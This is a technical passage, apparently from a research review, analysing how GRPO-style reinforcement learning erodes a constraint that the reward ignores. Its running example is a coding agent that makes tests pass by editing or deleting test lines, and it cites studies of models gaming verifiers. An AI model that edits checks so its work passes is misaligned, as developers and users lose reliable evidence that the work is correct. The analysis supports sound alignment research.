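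In one test, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. An AI judge with a rubric supplied the reward, and a second judge without the rubric supplied a score for comparison. A third judge, which took no part in training, gave the STAR-GRPO model 0.317 and the ordinary GRPO model 0.271, although the STAR-GRPO model scored slightly lower on the training reward (0.549 against 0.564). This test isolates the effect of the reliabilities better than their other test, in which STAR-GRPO also switched to optimising the more trustworthy of two scores.

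The method helps only if the second score changes when the constraint is violated. Tian and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, one cannot detect an inflated score from the training reward alone, and that the disagreement between the two scores is no help if both are inflated equally. For the coding agent, running the original tests would give a useful second score. But a developer who can run them could also use the result as the reward, which would then no longer ignore the constraint.

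### Early luck on the hard prompt

On the hard prompt, a rollout succeeds while violating the constraint with probability 0.009 and succeeds while complying with probability 0.00099. A group of 16 contains at least one violating success about 13.5% of the time and at least one compliant success about 1.6% of the time. In about 85% of groups, all 16 rollouts fail, so the policy doesn't change.

A violating success thus turns up in about one group in seven, and a proper fix in about one in 64. Whichever appears first is usually the only success in its group and gets the full +3.87. The proper fix appears first in about one run in ten.

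That early reinforcement makes the same kind of success more likely to appear again. Suppose, generously, that one update doubles the probability of the success it reinforces. A violating success would go from 0.9% to 1.8% of rollouts, and its chance of appearing in the next group from 13.5% to 25%. A proper fix that came up first would go from 0.099% to 0.198%, still well below the 0.9% for violating successes. To become more common than violating successes, proper fixes would need four such doublings before the first violating success appeared. One group in which a proper fix comes up first is therefore not enough to preserve the constraint here, though it could be if the two kinds of success were about equally rare.

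Chance differences between groups average out across many prompts. If the training set contains a thousand prompts like this one and the algorithm samples a group for each, about 135 groups will contain a success that violates the constraint and about 16 will contain a proper fix.

Sampling small groups also slows the average erosion of compliance, mainly on hard prompts, without changing its direction. When advantages are divided by the standard deviation, averaging the covariance rule over all possible groups of 16 gives a rate of −0.016 on the easy prompt and −0.033 on the hard one, compared with −0.017 and −0.089 for the exact update. The rates differ more on the hard prompt because the exact update gives a success there an advantage of nearly +10, while no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, or about 3.87.

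### Random drift when complying makes no difference

Sampling can change a habit that the exact update leaves alone, such as writing comments in British spelling half the time. If half of all rollouts pass the tests, whatever their spelling, then in a sampled group of 16, five of the eight rollouts with British spelling may happen to pass, against three of the other eight. The update from that group makes British spelling more common, though the update from the next group may make it less common.

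Applying the covariance rule to a mixed group gives the typical size of these random changes. Standardised advantages have a mean square of 1, so the change in the compliance rate c has a standard deviation of

α × √(c(1 − c)/G)

For c = 50%, G = 16 and α = 0.1, that is 1.25 percentage points per update. Independent steps form a random walk, so after 100 updates compliance has typically moved about 12 points up or down. Groups four times as large would halve the drift. At 99% compliance, a single step is only about 0.25 points.

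Biologists call the corresponding process genetic drift. With α = 1, the formula is the same as for a population of G individuals in the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of random changes in gene frequencies. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) derives similar dynamics for a natural policy gradient with two actions and normally distributed rewards. Its equations have a random term and a selection term proportional to the difference in average reward. When the average rewards are equal, the selection term is zero but the random term remains. The equations also include a small "mutation" term, proportional to α², that pushes the probability toward 50%. In that model, the probability of a neutral habit that starts at 99% would fluctuate randomly and also decline slightly on average.

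A real difference in success rates between compliant and violating rollouts gives the drift a direction. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies GRPO with a verifier that makes mistakes. In its analysis, the outcome depends on the rate at which the verifier passes good solutions minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. If compliant rollouts replace good solutions and violating rollouts replace bad ones, this difference is p_c − p_v, the last factor in the covariance rule. When Qwen-2.5-3B was trained to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose if the difference was positive and fell if it was negative. The sign rule therefore held with finite groups in a real language model, although the experiment tested code correctness and not a constraint.

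Drift also changes the ratio of compliant to violating successes, which the exact natural-gradient update keeps fixed. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) argues more generally that because GRPO scores all correct solutions equally, it does not protect their proportions from sampling noise.

Under ordinary gradients, the noise compounds, because the more probable of two equally rewarded responses gains probability faster. Lochab and colleagues compare this to a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball of one color adds more balls of that color. In one of their simulations, several correct answers began with equal probability, and GRPO concentrated on whichever one happened to get ahead early. The same could happen to two successful responses that start out about equally common, one obeying the constraint and the other violating it, and which one survives would depend on chance.

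The drift continues only while groups contain both passing and failing rollouts. If a model learns to pass the tests every time, every advantage becomes zero, and the habit stays at whatever level it had reached.

### Clipping

PPO's clipped objective, which GRPO inherits, caps how much a rare response's probability can gain from one batch. In the whole-response version that He and colleagues use, with ε = 0.2, a violating success that starts at 0.9% probability on the hard prompt would stop gaining at about 1.08%, whether its advantage was +1 or +3.87.

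The cap does not reliably hold a response's growth in probability to 20%. It has no effect if the algorithm takes only one step per batch. Wang and colleagues add that clipping limits the ratio, not the advantage, so the full advantage of +3.87 enters the first step. That step can push the response's probability past the limit, and the objective does not correct the overshoot. Many implementations also clip each token separately, so the probability of a long response can grow by much more than 20%.

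The upper clipping limit restricts only uncommon tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach its limit at 1.08, which is impossible, while a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Clipping therefore slows the increase in probability of a rare choice, such as opening the test file.

If a response's probability grew 20% per batch, it could go from one in a billion to 50% in about 110 batches, provided every batch contained the response. But with groups of 16, it would take about 60 million groups on average to sample the response even once. Extremely rare violations are therefore held back mainly by how rarely they are sampled, and clipping adds little.

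Lochab and colleagues call the loss of a response irreversible once its probability is far below 1/G. That is fair for a short run, but a response with a probability of one in 10,000 still appears about once in 625 groups of 16. If it succeeds while the other 15 fail, it gets the same advantage of +3.87 as any other lone success.

### Discarding uniform groups

Skipping uniform groups and sampling until the batch is full, as He and colleagues do, puts more informative groups into each update without changing which way the remaining groups push the policy.

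On the easy prompt, about 98% of groups of 16 are mixed, so discarding the rest changes almost nothing. On the hard prompt, only 15% are mixed. A batch drawn entirely from such prompts would need nearly seven times as many rollouts to fill, and about nine in ten of the groups kept would contain a violating success. The compliance rate would then fall by about 0.22 per unit of step size for each group kept, compared with 0.033 for each group sampled, so the violation would become common in fewer updates.

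He et al. note that in algorithms with a KL penalty, a uniform group still produces a gradient from that penalty, even though its advantages are all zero. Filtering out the group also removes this gradient.

### A learned value baseline

PPO's critic predicts the reward without using the other rollouts in the group. If it has learned that the hard prompt's success rate is about 1%, a success has an advantage of about +0.99, whether or not it is the only one in its batch, and a failure has an advantage of about −0.01. A batch of failures therefore still changes the policy slightly. A success that violates the constraint lowers the advantages of other rollouts only later, after the critic has learned to predict a higher reward.

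A critic's prediction can also change in the middle of a rollout. Before the agent touches the test file, an accurate critic would predict a reward of about 0.01. After a typical edit, it would predict about 0.9. Depending on how the implementation spreads credit over time, the edit can get most of the positive advantage, while GRPO would divide the credit equally among all forty commands. Training with an accurate critic would therefore reinforce the violating step more precisely.

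How much this matters in practice is unclear. Wang and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on a model with half a billion parameters and measured average scores of 34.0 and 34.2 across eight mathematics benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not test whether either method preserved a constraint.

### Are rare successes over- or underweighted?

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO gives too much weight to rare successes, which may be lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing would average four successes in a group of 16. A group with only one success did worse than chance, yet that success gets an advantage of +3.87. The same problem affects search agents, which earn full reward for a correct final answer even after redundant or invalid searches.

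SignBalance, an alternative to GRPO, gives every success an advantage of +1 and sets the failures' advantages so that the total is zero. On the half-billion-parameter model, it raised the average over the eight benchmarks from GRPO's 34.2 to 36.6. The largest gains were on multiple-choice tests, as the theory predicts. On MATH-500, where answers are open-ended, the score fell from 56.6 to 53.6.

The large weight on lone successes follows algebraically from the formula, but the evidence that this weight leads models to guess is less direct. The 6.3-point gain on SAT-Math apparently amounts to four questions, since every reported score is a multiple of 1/64. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation and so roughly halves the relative weight of a lone success, scored the same on average as GRPO. DAPO, another variant, came within 0.4 points of SignBalance. Wang and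 colleagues did not measure how often training reinforced a guess.

In *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2026) treat the same large advantages as useful. They use the size of the advantage as an extra weight, because a correct answer among many wrong ones may contain reasoning that the model should use more often. The reward is the same whether the answer came from such reasoning, a lucky guess or an edited test.

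He et al. reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that GRPO neglects rare successes. They ranked their theorem-proving model's attempts at each theorem by their probability under the initial model. Training usually made successful proofs more probable if they were already likely, but almost never did so for the least likely ones. The trained model did better than the original when each had a few attempts per theorem, but worse when each had hundreds.

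He and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the optimizer rather than the objective, and they saw the same bias in a small network with 128 actions. The objective depends on probability ratios, so doubling the probability of a rare proof counts as much as doubling that of a common one. One explanation is that ordinary gradients give a head start to the more probable of two equal successes. In their experiments, extra passes over each batch reduced the bias, probably because common proofs reached the clipping limit first and the later steps then acted on the rare ones.

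Both findings can hold because they compare different things. Wang and colleagues compare groups of rollouts from different prompts and find that a success weighs more on a prompt where success is rare. He and colleagues compare successes on the same prompt, which all have the same advantage, and find that the likelier ones still gain probability more often.

The extra weight only partly makes up for rarity. In a large group with a low success rate p, each success has an advantage of about 1/√p. Successes occur with frequency p, so their total push is proportional to √p. If success becomes a hundred times rarer, each success gets ten times the advantage, but the total push falls to a tenth. Without the division by the standard deviation, it falls to about a hundredth. In small groups, the advantage cannot exceed √(G − 1), so the compensation is even weaker.

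On the easy prompt, a violating success is usually in a group with compliant ones, so the relevant effect is the bias toward likely responses that He and colleagues describe. This bias protects the constraint unless the compliant fixes are so varied that the single obvious deletion is the most likely success. On the hard prompt, the violating success is usually the only success in its group, so it gets the large advantage that Wang and colleagues describe.

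Methods that reinforce rare solutions more strongly can do the same for rare violations. He et al. propose an "unlikeliness reward" that cuts the reward of the most probable success in a group by up to a quarter and leaves that of the least probable almost unchanged. If the violation is the less likely success on the easy prompt, it would then earn more than a proper fix instead of the same reward. *F-GRPO* multiplies every advantage in a group by a power of the group's failure rate. With an exponent of 1, a lone success among 16 rollouts keeps 15/16 of its advantage, while a success in a group where half the rollouts succeed keeps half, so the ratio between their advantages grows from 3.9 to 7.3.

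Lochab and colleagues' method aims to give every correct response equal probability. If the correct responses were a thousand distinct patches and one deletion that violates the constraint, violations would occur about 0.1% of the time. If all the patches counted as one strategy and the deletion as another, and each strategy got equal probability, violations would rise to 50%.

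## What a KL penalty to the reference policy protects

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting point by lowering the training objective as the policy gets farther from the reference policy. Neither the exact update nor its sampled version has such a limit on its own. With the penalty, training has an end point that we can find with a short calculation, still assuming that every response has its own adjustable probability.

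### The optimum in closed form

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

J(π) = sum over y of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Take a policy q that multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), and then divides by a constant Z so that the results sum to 1:

q(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

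J(π) = β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero if π equals q and negative otherwise, so q is the only optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the formula as a weighted geometric average of the reference policy, with weight 1, and the exponentiated reward, with weight 1/β.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum under the KL penalty is the reference policy with the probability of every success multiplied by e^(1/β) and the whole distribution then rescaled. Training without the penalty for time t, using the natural-gradient update from the theory section, does the same with a factor of e^t. The penalised optimum is therefore the policy that unpenalised training reaches at time 1/β.

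### When compliant rollouts also succeed

Two responses with the same reward have their reference probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays what it was under the reference policy. On the easy prompt, the ratio of violating to compliant successes stays at 1 to 22 for any β, and violations never exceed 4.3% of rollouts.

The exact natural gradient keeps this ratio without any penalty. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the ratio when something else disturbs it, such as sampling noise or the tendency of ordinary gradients to favour the likelier of two equally rewarded successes. On the easy prompt with compliant successes spread over a thousand patches, training with ordinary gradients ended with 100% violations. The penalised optimum for that prompt has at most 4.3%, whichever update rule is used to reach it.

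The pull is weak if β is small. Under the natural gradient, the log of the ratio returns to its reference value at rate β, so a deviation halves in a time of 0.69/β. With a step size of 0.1, that takes about 170 updates at β = 0.04 and about 6,900 at β = 0.001. For the habit of using British spelling in half of all rollouts, β = 0.04 would limit random drift to about 14 percentage points either way. Without the penalty, the drift could keep growing.

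A small difference in reward can still overcome the penalty. In the earlier example with a length penalty, a proper fix earned 0.95 and deleting a line earned 1. At the optimum, the ratio of deletions to fixes is e^(0.05/β) times the ratio under the reference policy. At β = 0.04 this factor is 3.5, and violations make up 14% of successes. At β = 0.01 it is 148, and violations make up 87%.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of this result for strategies, which they define as groups of responses that training reinforces or suppresses together. The best strategy takes nearly all the probability if its lead in reward is large enough relative to β. The same holds if the penalty uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. In their experiments on mathematics, accuracy eventually collapsed with either penalty, as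 it did without one. The theorem applies whether or not the best strategy respects a constraint, so if that strategy is compliant, concentrating probability on it preserves compliance.

### When only violations succeed

Now suppose that a task cannot be solved without breaking the constraint, that violations always succeed, and that they start at 1% of rollouts. Their share at the optimum is

0.01 × e^(1/β) / (0.01 × e^(1/β) + 0.99)

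The table compares this case with the two prompts of the running example and with a violation that starts at one in a billion.

| β | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Only violations succeed, from 1% | Only violations succeed, from one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.7% | below 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 6.3% | 7% | below 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 54% | 60% | below 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 4.3% | 90% | 99.6% | below 0.01% |
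| 0.04 | 4.3% | 90% | over 99.99% | 98.6% |

The change between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1 is abrupt because a complete switch to violations has a fixed KL divergence from the reference. A policy that always violates makes a 1% behaviour a hundred times as likely, so its divergence is ln(100), or 4.6 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). The penalty for switching is therefore 4.6β, and the gain in average reward is 0.99. Switching completely is better than keeping the reference policy if β is below about 0.215. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.46.

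The KL penalty for a behaviour depends only on how rare it was under the reference policy. Deleting a line from a test file and wiping a production database add the same 4.6 nats if both started at 1%. Harmless changes can add much more, about 20 nats if training makes each of the 2,000 tokens in a typical response 1% more likely. A later section covers a proof that regularisation cannot single out violations.

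The KL penalty for a violation grows only logarithmically with its rarity under the reference policy. A one-in-a-billion violation adds 20.7 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.83 at β = 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*. This is less than the reward of 1, so the optimal policy violates the constraint almost always. In practice, as with clipping, such a violation stays rare because sampling almost never produces it.

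On the hard prompt, the penalty is even smaller for the violation than for a proper fix. A policy that always fixes the bug properly is 6.9 nats from the reference, because the reference does so just 0.099% of the time, while a policy that always passes by editing the tests is 4.7 nats away.

A larger β would hold violations down, but it would also limit legitimate learning. At β = 0.5, violations stay at 7% in the violation-only task, but the success rate on the easy prompt stops at 66%, compared with 97% at β = 0.2. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes KL regularisation as opposing the pressure toward a collapse in diversity without removing it, so developers have to tune it carefully.

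The penalty does prevent either behaviour from disappearing entirely. In their model of noisy verifiers, Rad and colleagues show that any penalty coefficient β above zero replaces total success or total failure with a stable mixture of the two. But as β approaches zero, the mixture can come arbitrarily close to total failure.

### A bound on safety drift

The closed form also gives the change in compliance over a whole run. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive it with a two-stage model of how a language model answers. The model first picks a "token path", meaning a general pattern for the answer, and then generates the tokens. Each path has a fixed success rate g and a fixed safety rate s. Their first theorem is the closed-form optimum for paths, which multiplies each path's reference probability by w = e^(g/β). Their second theorem limits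 the change in average safety:

|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / average of w

The covariance and the average are both taken over the reference policy. Substituting the closed form shows that the two sides are equal and that the sign of the covariance gives the direction of the change. The equation is the counterpart, for a whole run, of the covariance rule for a single update.

If safety and success are statistically independent, their covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged. Cho and colleagues expect well-designed rewards to make the two independent, for example by giving no reward outside the targeted task. Using British spelling in code comments is independent of success, but obeying the ban on editing tests is not, because rollouts that break the ban succeed more often than those that comply. With the four cells as paths and β = 0.1, compliance with the ban falls by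 3.3 percentage points on the easy prompt and by 88.7 on the hard one.

Cho and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound for when independence fails. Safety changes by at most √χ², where χ² is the average squared relative change in the paths' probabilities. At β = 0.1, this bound is 2.0 on the easy prompt and 9.9 on the hard one. Because safety is a rate between 0 and 1, it cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for both prompts.

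The prediction also depends on what counts as a path. Suppose there are only two, complying and violating, with fixed success rates of 20% and 90%. Training can then shift probability between them but cannot make compliant rollouts more successful. At β = 0.1, the violation rate on the easy prompt becomes 92% instead of 4.3%. A real agent is probably somewhere in between, since it can learn which approaches tend to work but cannot always tell a correct patch from a nearly correct one. The 4.3% figure therefore assumes that training makes compliant attempts reliable.

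All these results apply to one prompt at a time. Cho and colleagues' safety measurements, covered in a later section, used harmful requests from outside the training task. Training could affect the responses to those requests only through shared parameters.

### GRPO's division weakens the penalty

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the reward, σ, but doesn't divide the penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages of a success and a failure differ by 1/σ. Since σ is at most 0.5, this difference is at least 2, compared with 1 for undivided rewards. The division therefore weakens the penalty relative to the reward at least as much as halving β would.

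Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what follows over many updates. His idealised GRPO has no clipping. In each iteration, it finds the exact optimum for the current advantages and then recomputes the advantages from the new policy. If the success rate is p, the next one is

p_new = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) × e^(−1/(βσ)))

where p_ref is the reference policy's success rate and σ = √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh adds a small constant under the root so that σ never reaches zero.

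A fixed point is a success rate that this formula leaves unchanged. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is higher than p_ref, so GRPO with a penalty still raises the success rate. A prompt can have several fixed points, and complete success is almost always one of them. The convergence proof covers only starting points close to a fixed point and requires a condition on β.

The formula has no term for violations, but all successes receive the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same through every iteration. On the hard prompt with β = 0.5, a single iteration raises the success rate from 1% to almost 100% and the violation rate to 90%. With undivided rewards, the same β kept violations to 6.3%. If the algorithm takes many small steps instead of solving each iteration exactly, the success rate stops at a lower fixed point of 38%, and about a third of rollouts contain violations.

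Mroueh tested the theory by training a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics at β = 0.1. The average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the data. Success rates on some prompts quickly reached 100%, others oscillated, and those on prompts the initial model never solved hardly changed. At this β, the formula predicts near-certain success on almost every prompt the model sometimes solves, so the run ended well short of its theoretical end point. A short run may also stop before a violation has spread as far as the table suggests.

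### Estimating the penalty from rollouts

Computing the exact KL divergence would require a sum over all possible responses, so algorithms estimate it from the tokens they sample. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators. Let u be a sampled token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one:

K1 = −log u

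K3 = u − 1 − log u

Both estimates have the correct average, and K3 usually has less noise. But training uses the estimate's gradient, which can be wrong even if the estimate is right. Software that differentiates the estimate treats the sampled tokens as fixed, although changing the policy also changes which tokens it samples. The result therefore depends on whether developers subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss (the quantity that training minimises).

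| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' on-policy runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | That of the intended KL penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | That of a different divergence | Stable |

If a developer puts K1 in the loss, the KL penalty set in the configuration file does not act as a penalty, whatever the value of β. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the stable runs with K1 in the loss performed about as well as runs without a penalty.

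GRPO's version approximates the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's tokens instead of the trained policy's. Vojnovic and Yun reach the same conclusion for whole responses, although they call this divergence the reverse KL. This penalty leads to a different optimum from the exponential formula, although responses with equal rewards still keep their reference proportions. In the violation-only task with undivided rewards, violations rise from 1% to 51% for β = 0.5, 80% for 0.2, 90% for 0.1 and 96% for 0.04. At the smaller values, about a fraction β of rollouts still comply.

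GRPO's penalty does less than the intended penalty to stop a violation from spreading at first, but more to keep compliance from disappearing. For a violation that depends on a single choice, GRPO's penalty pulls down the logit of the violating option by β times the increase in its probability over the reference policy. At a violation rate of 10%, the pull is 0.09β, compared with 0.22β for the intended penalty. At 99%, it is 0.98β, compared with 0.09β.

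Dividing by the standard deviation removes most of that remaining compliance. Vojnovic and Yun report that TRL, a widely used training library, had a default coefficient of 0.04 when they wrote. At that value, with large groups, compliance in the violation-only task would fall to about 0.16%. They conclude more generally that the final policy may mostly reflect the reward at such coefficients.

### Moving references and small coefficients

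The closed form assumes a fixed reference policy. Resetting the reference to the current policy during training lets violations build up with each round. In the violation-only task with β = 0.5 and the intended penalty, the first round raises the violation rate from 1% to 7%. Resetting the reference and training to the new optimum raises it to 36%, and two more rounds raise it to 80% and then 97%. After n rounds, the policy is the same as after a single round with a coefficient of β/n.

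Shah and colleagues mention regular resets of the reference policy as a way to close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. The extra freedom that lets the policy improve also lets it abandon a constraint. A moving-average anchor, such as the one *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes, raises a similar problem if it follows the policy, because the penalty gradually stops counting earlier drift.

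Many KL coefficients in current use are too small to protect a constraint, even with a fixed reference. Cho and colleagues appear to have used 0.0001 for their 7B model and 0.001 for their 32B model. At 0.001, a policy that goes from violating a constraint 1% of the time to violating it every time incurs a penalty of less than 0.005 points of reward. The recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi apply no KL penalty.

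### Experiments that vary β

There is little direct experimental evidence on whether a larger β preserves behaviour that the reward ignores. The closest comes from Shah and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with several values of β between 0.05 and 1. They also tested the models on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the reward never measured.

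In the comparison for Qwen2.5-7B, a larger β lowered performance. At β = 0.05, using the K1 estimator in the reward gave a score in the three sciences that was 19% higher, in relative terms, than using K3 in the loss. These results are weak evidence about constraints because better reasoning in mathematics can help with physics questions, so the reward may have improved both, whereas editing the tests earns the reward by breaking the instruction.

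Shah and colleagues also studied asynchronous training, in which the policy changes while older versions are still producing rollouts. In a number puzzle, a penalty with β = 0.005 stabilised runs that were unstable without one. At that value, the penalty for switching completely to a violation that began at 1% would be 0.023. A penalty can therefore keep training stable while barely protecting a constraint.

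Mroueh cites Lambert and colleagues (2024), who found reward hacking at low KL regularisation in Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. The rewards checked whether responses met explicit constraints, and models learned to satisfy the checks at the expense of quality. This supports the direction the theory predicts, but it does not test whether models keep following an instruction that the reward ignores.

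### Staying close without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning keeps the trained model close to the original even without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce fixed example answers.

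At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning retained more of their earlier abilities. The benchmarks for those abilities included IFEval, which tests whether a language model follows explicit instructions. Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. A quadratic function of that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

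Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, which are rollouts from the model being trained. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that trained on both good and bad answers from outside sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the lower forgetting to on-policy data rather than KL regularisation.

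They support this with a theorem for rewards of 0 and 1. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest in KL divergence to the starting policy, among all feasible policies that always succeed. If the probability of every response can be adjusted freely, sampling the original model and discarding the failures gives the same policy.

The closest policy to the reference that always succeeds can still violate the constraint. On the easy prompt, it is 1.6 nats from the reference and violates the constraint 4.3% of the time. On the hard prompt, it is 4.6 nats away and violates the constraint 90% of the time. The closest policy that always succeeds and always complies on that prompt is 6.9 nats away. If every successful response violates the constraint, any policy that always succeeds also always violates it.

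Ordinary gradient steps may not find the closest policy. In the example with a thousand patches, they converge to the single deletion, which is 4.7 nats from the starting policy, although a fully successful policy exists at 1.6 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger divergence causes more forgetting or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. They also did not study online methods that learn from off-policy data, as asynchronous training does.

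The average divergence can also stay small when the policy changes a lot on a few prompts. Suppose that violating the constraint is the only way to succeed on 1% of the training prompts, and that the policy initially violates it in 1% of its responses to those prompts. If training raises that rate to 100% and leaves the policy unchanged on all other prompts, the average divergence rises by only 0.046 nats.

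## Shared parameters: how compliance changes without a sampled violation

In the calculations so far, each response had its own adjustable probability. Apart from the small effect of rescaling, a violation could become more common only if the algorithm sampled it and it earned the reward. But a language model uses the same weights to produce every response to every prompt. An update that reinforces one response also changes the probabilities of others, so compliance on a prompt can fall even when every rollout for that prompt respected the constraint.

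### How an update on one prompt affects another

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known formula for this effect. For a small step along the exact gradient, the log-probability of a response y to a prompt x changes by

Δ log π(y | x) = α × average over training prompts x′ of Cov(r(y′), K(y, y′))

where y′ stands for the policy's responses to x′. K(y, y′) is the inner product of the gradients of log π(y | x) and log π(y′ | x′), which one gets by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It measures how much a small step that makes y′ more likely also makes y more likely. If K is negative, reinforcing y′ makes y less likely.

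If each prompt had its own weights, K would be zero for any two different prompts, and only a prompt's own rollouts would change its behavior. Now suppose the prompts share weights and a violating success on the hard prompt doubles the odds of editing the tests there, from 1% to about 2%. If K between an edit on the hard prompt and one on the easy prompt is half as large as K between the hard-prompt edit and itself, the log-odds of an edit on the easy prompt rise by half as much. The violation rate on the easy prompt then goes from 1% to 1.4%, even if all 16 of its own rollouts complied.

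*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives a token-by-token version of the formula. One part of K comes from the similarity between features, the vectors from which the network's last layer computes the next token. The average cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) between features from different samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Tomihari proves that if the features' inner products are never negative, this part of the update gives its largest boost to the reinforced token, whatever the context. The other part of K depends on the earlier layers and can distinguish contexts better, so high feature similarity alone does not show how far a habit will spread.

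### A shortcut that works on many prompts

One shortcut can work on many prompts whose honest solutions differ. Suppose a training set contains 100 different bugs, and reinforcing a response raises its log-odds by 0.1 on its own prompt. Deleting a failing line is a similar action on every prompt, so each reinforced deletion also adds 0.02 to the log-odds of deletion on every other prompt. The bug fixes have nothing in common, so reinforcing one doesn't make the others more likely. After one reinforced deletion and one reinforced fix per prompt, each fix has gained 0.1, while deletion has gained 0.1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.08 on every prompt. This multiplies the odds of deletion by eight, raising a 1% violation rate to 7.5%.

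The same sharing also makes a shortcut less likely if it usually fails. In a simplified case where all prompts have the same pass rate, Li and colleagues find that the shared part of the update favours a wrong answer if the K-weighted fraction of its probability that falls on prompts where it is accepted exceeds the pass rate. In the running example, 90% of edits succeed, so a shared tendency to edit grows while the model passes fewer than 90% of its tasks. Above 90%, edits do worse than average and the tendency shrinks.

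Li and colleagues tested the effect with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. The task had 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The accepted wrong answers ranged from a different one for each prompt to a single one shared by all 64. Before the reinforcement learning, supervised training taught the model to give these wrong answers occasionally, so that they made up about 13% of its rewarded answers.

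With sampled GRPO in groups of eight, that share fell by 10 percentage points when the accepted wrong answers all differed and rose by 66 points when they were all the same. When each prompt had its own copy of the network, trained with exact gradients, the number of prompts that accepted the same wrong answer made almost no difference. The gradients also fit the explanation. The average cosine similarity across prompts between the gradients for the accepted wrong answers was 0.02 when the answers all differed and 0.29 when they were the same. For correct answers, it was 0.03.

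The direction of the change was less reliable than its dependence on sharing. With exact gradients and the Adam optimizer, the universal wrong answer ended at 16% of rewarded answers, an increase within the noise of ten runs. With a step size three times larger, its share rose by 60 percentage points, and at still larger steps even wrong answers accepted on only one prompt became more common. The experiment also used identical strings across prompts, whereas deleting a failing line requires different text in each project. Nobody has measured whether the gradients for such edits align as well in a large model.

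If they do, developers should first close the loopholes that work on every prompt. Li and colleagues compared two ways to repair a verifier, both of which removed the same number of errors that it had accepted. One repair removed an error common to all prompts, and the other removed errors scattered across prompts. The first left the model more accurate than the second, by 8 points at the smaller of two step sizes and by 38 points at the larger.

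*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes a shortcut of this kind in larger language models. When asked to infer a general rule from labelled examples, models trained on verifiable rewards often list each example's label instead. The same listing strategy works on every such task, whereas the rule has to be inferred anew each time. In controlled training, checking only the labels produced the shortcut, and also requiring the answer to hold for logically equivalent versions of the task eliminated it.

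### Equal credit for every token

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO gives equal credit to every token in a response. This also reinforces successes in which the agent complied with the constraint without ever considering it.

Suppose half the rollouts on the hard prompt begin by restating the ban on editing tests. Those rollouts edit the tests 0.1% of the time and the others 1.9% of the time, for an overall rate of 1%. If both kinds succeed equally often, equal credit favours neither on average, although sampling noise can. But restating the ban uses tokens, and if the rollouts that skip it finish within the length limit slightly more often, training will gradually remove the restatement. The violation rate then approaches 1.9%, even if no violation has been reinforced.

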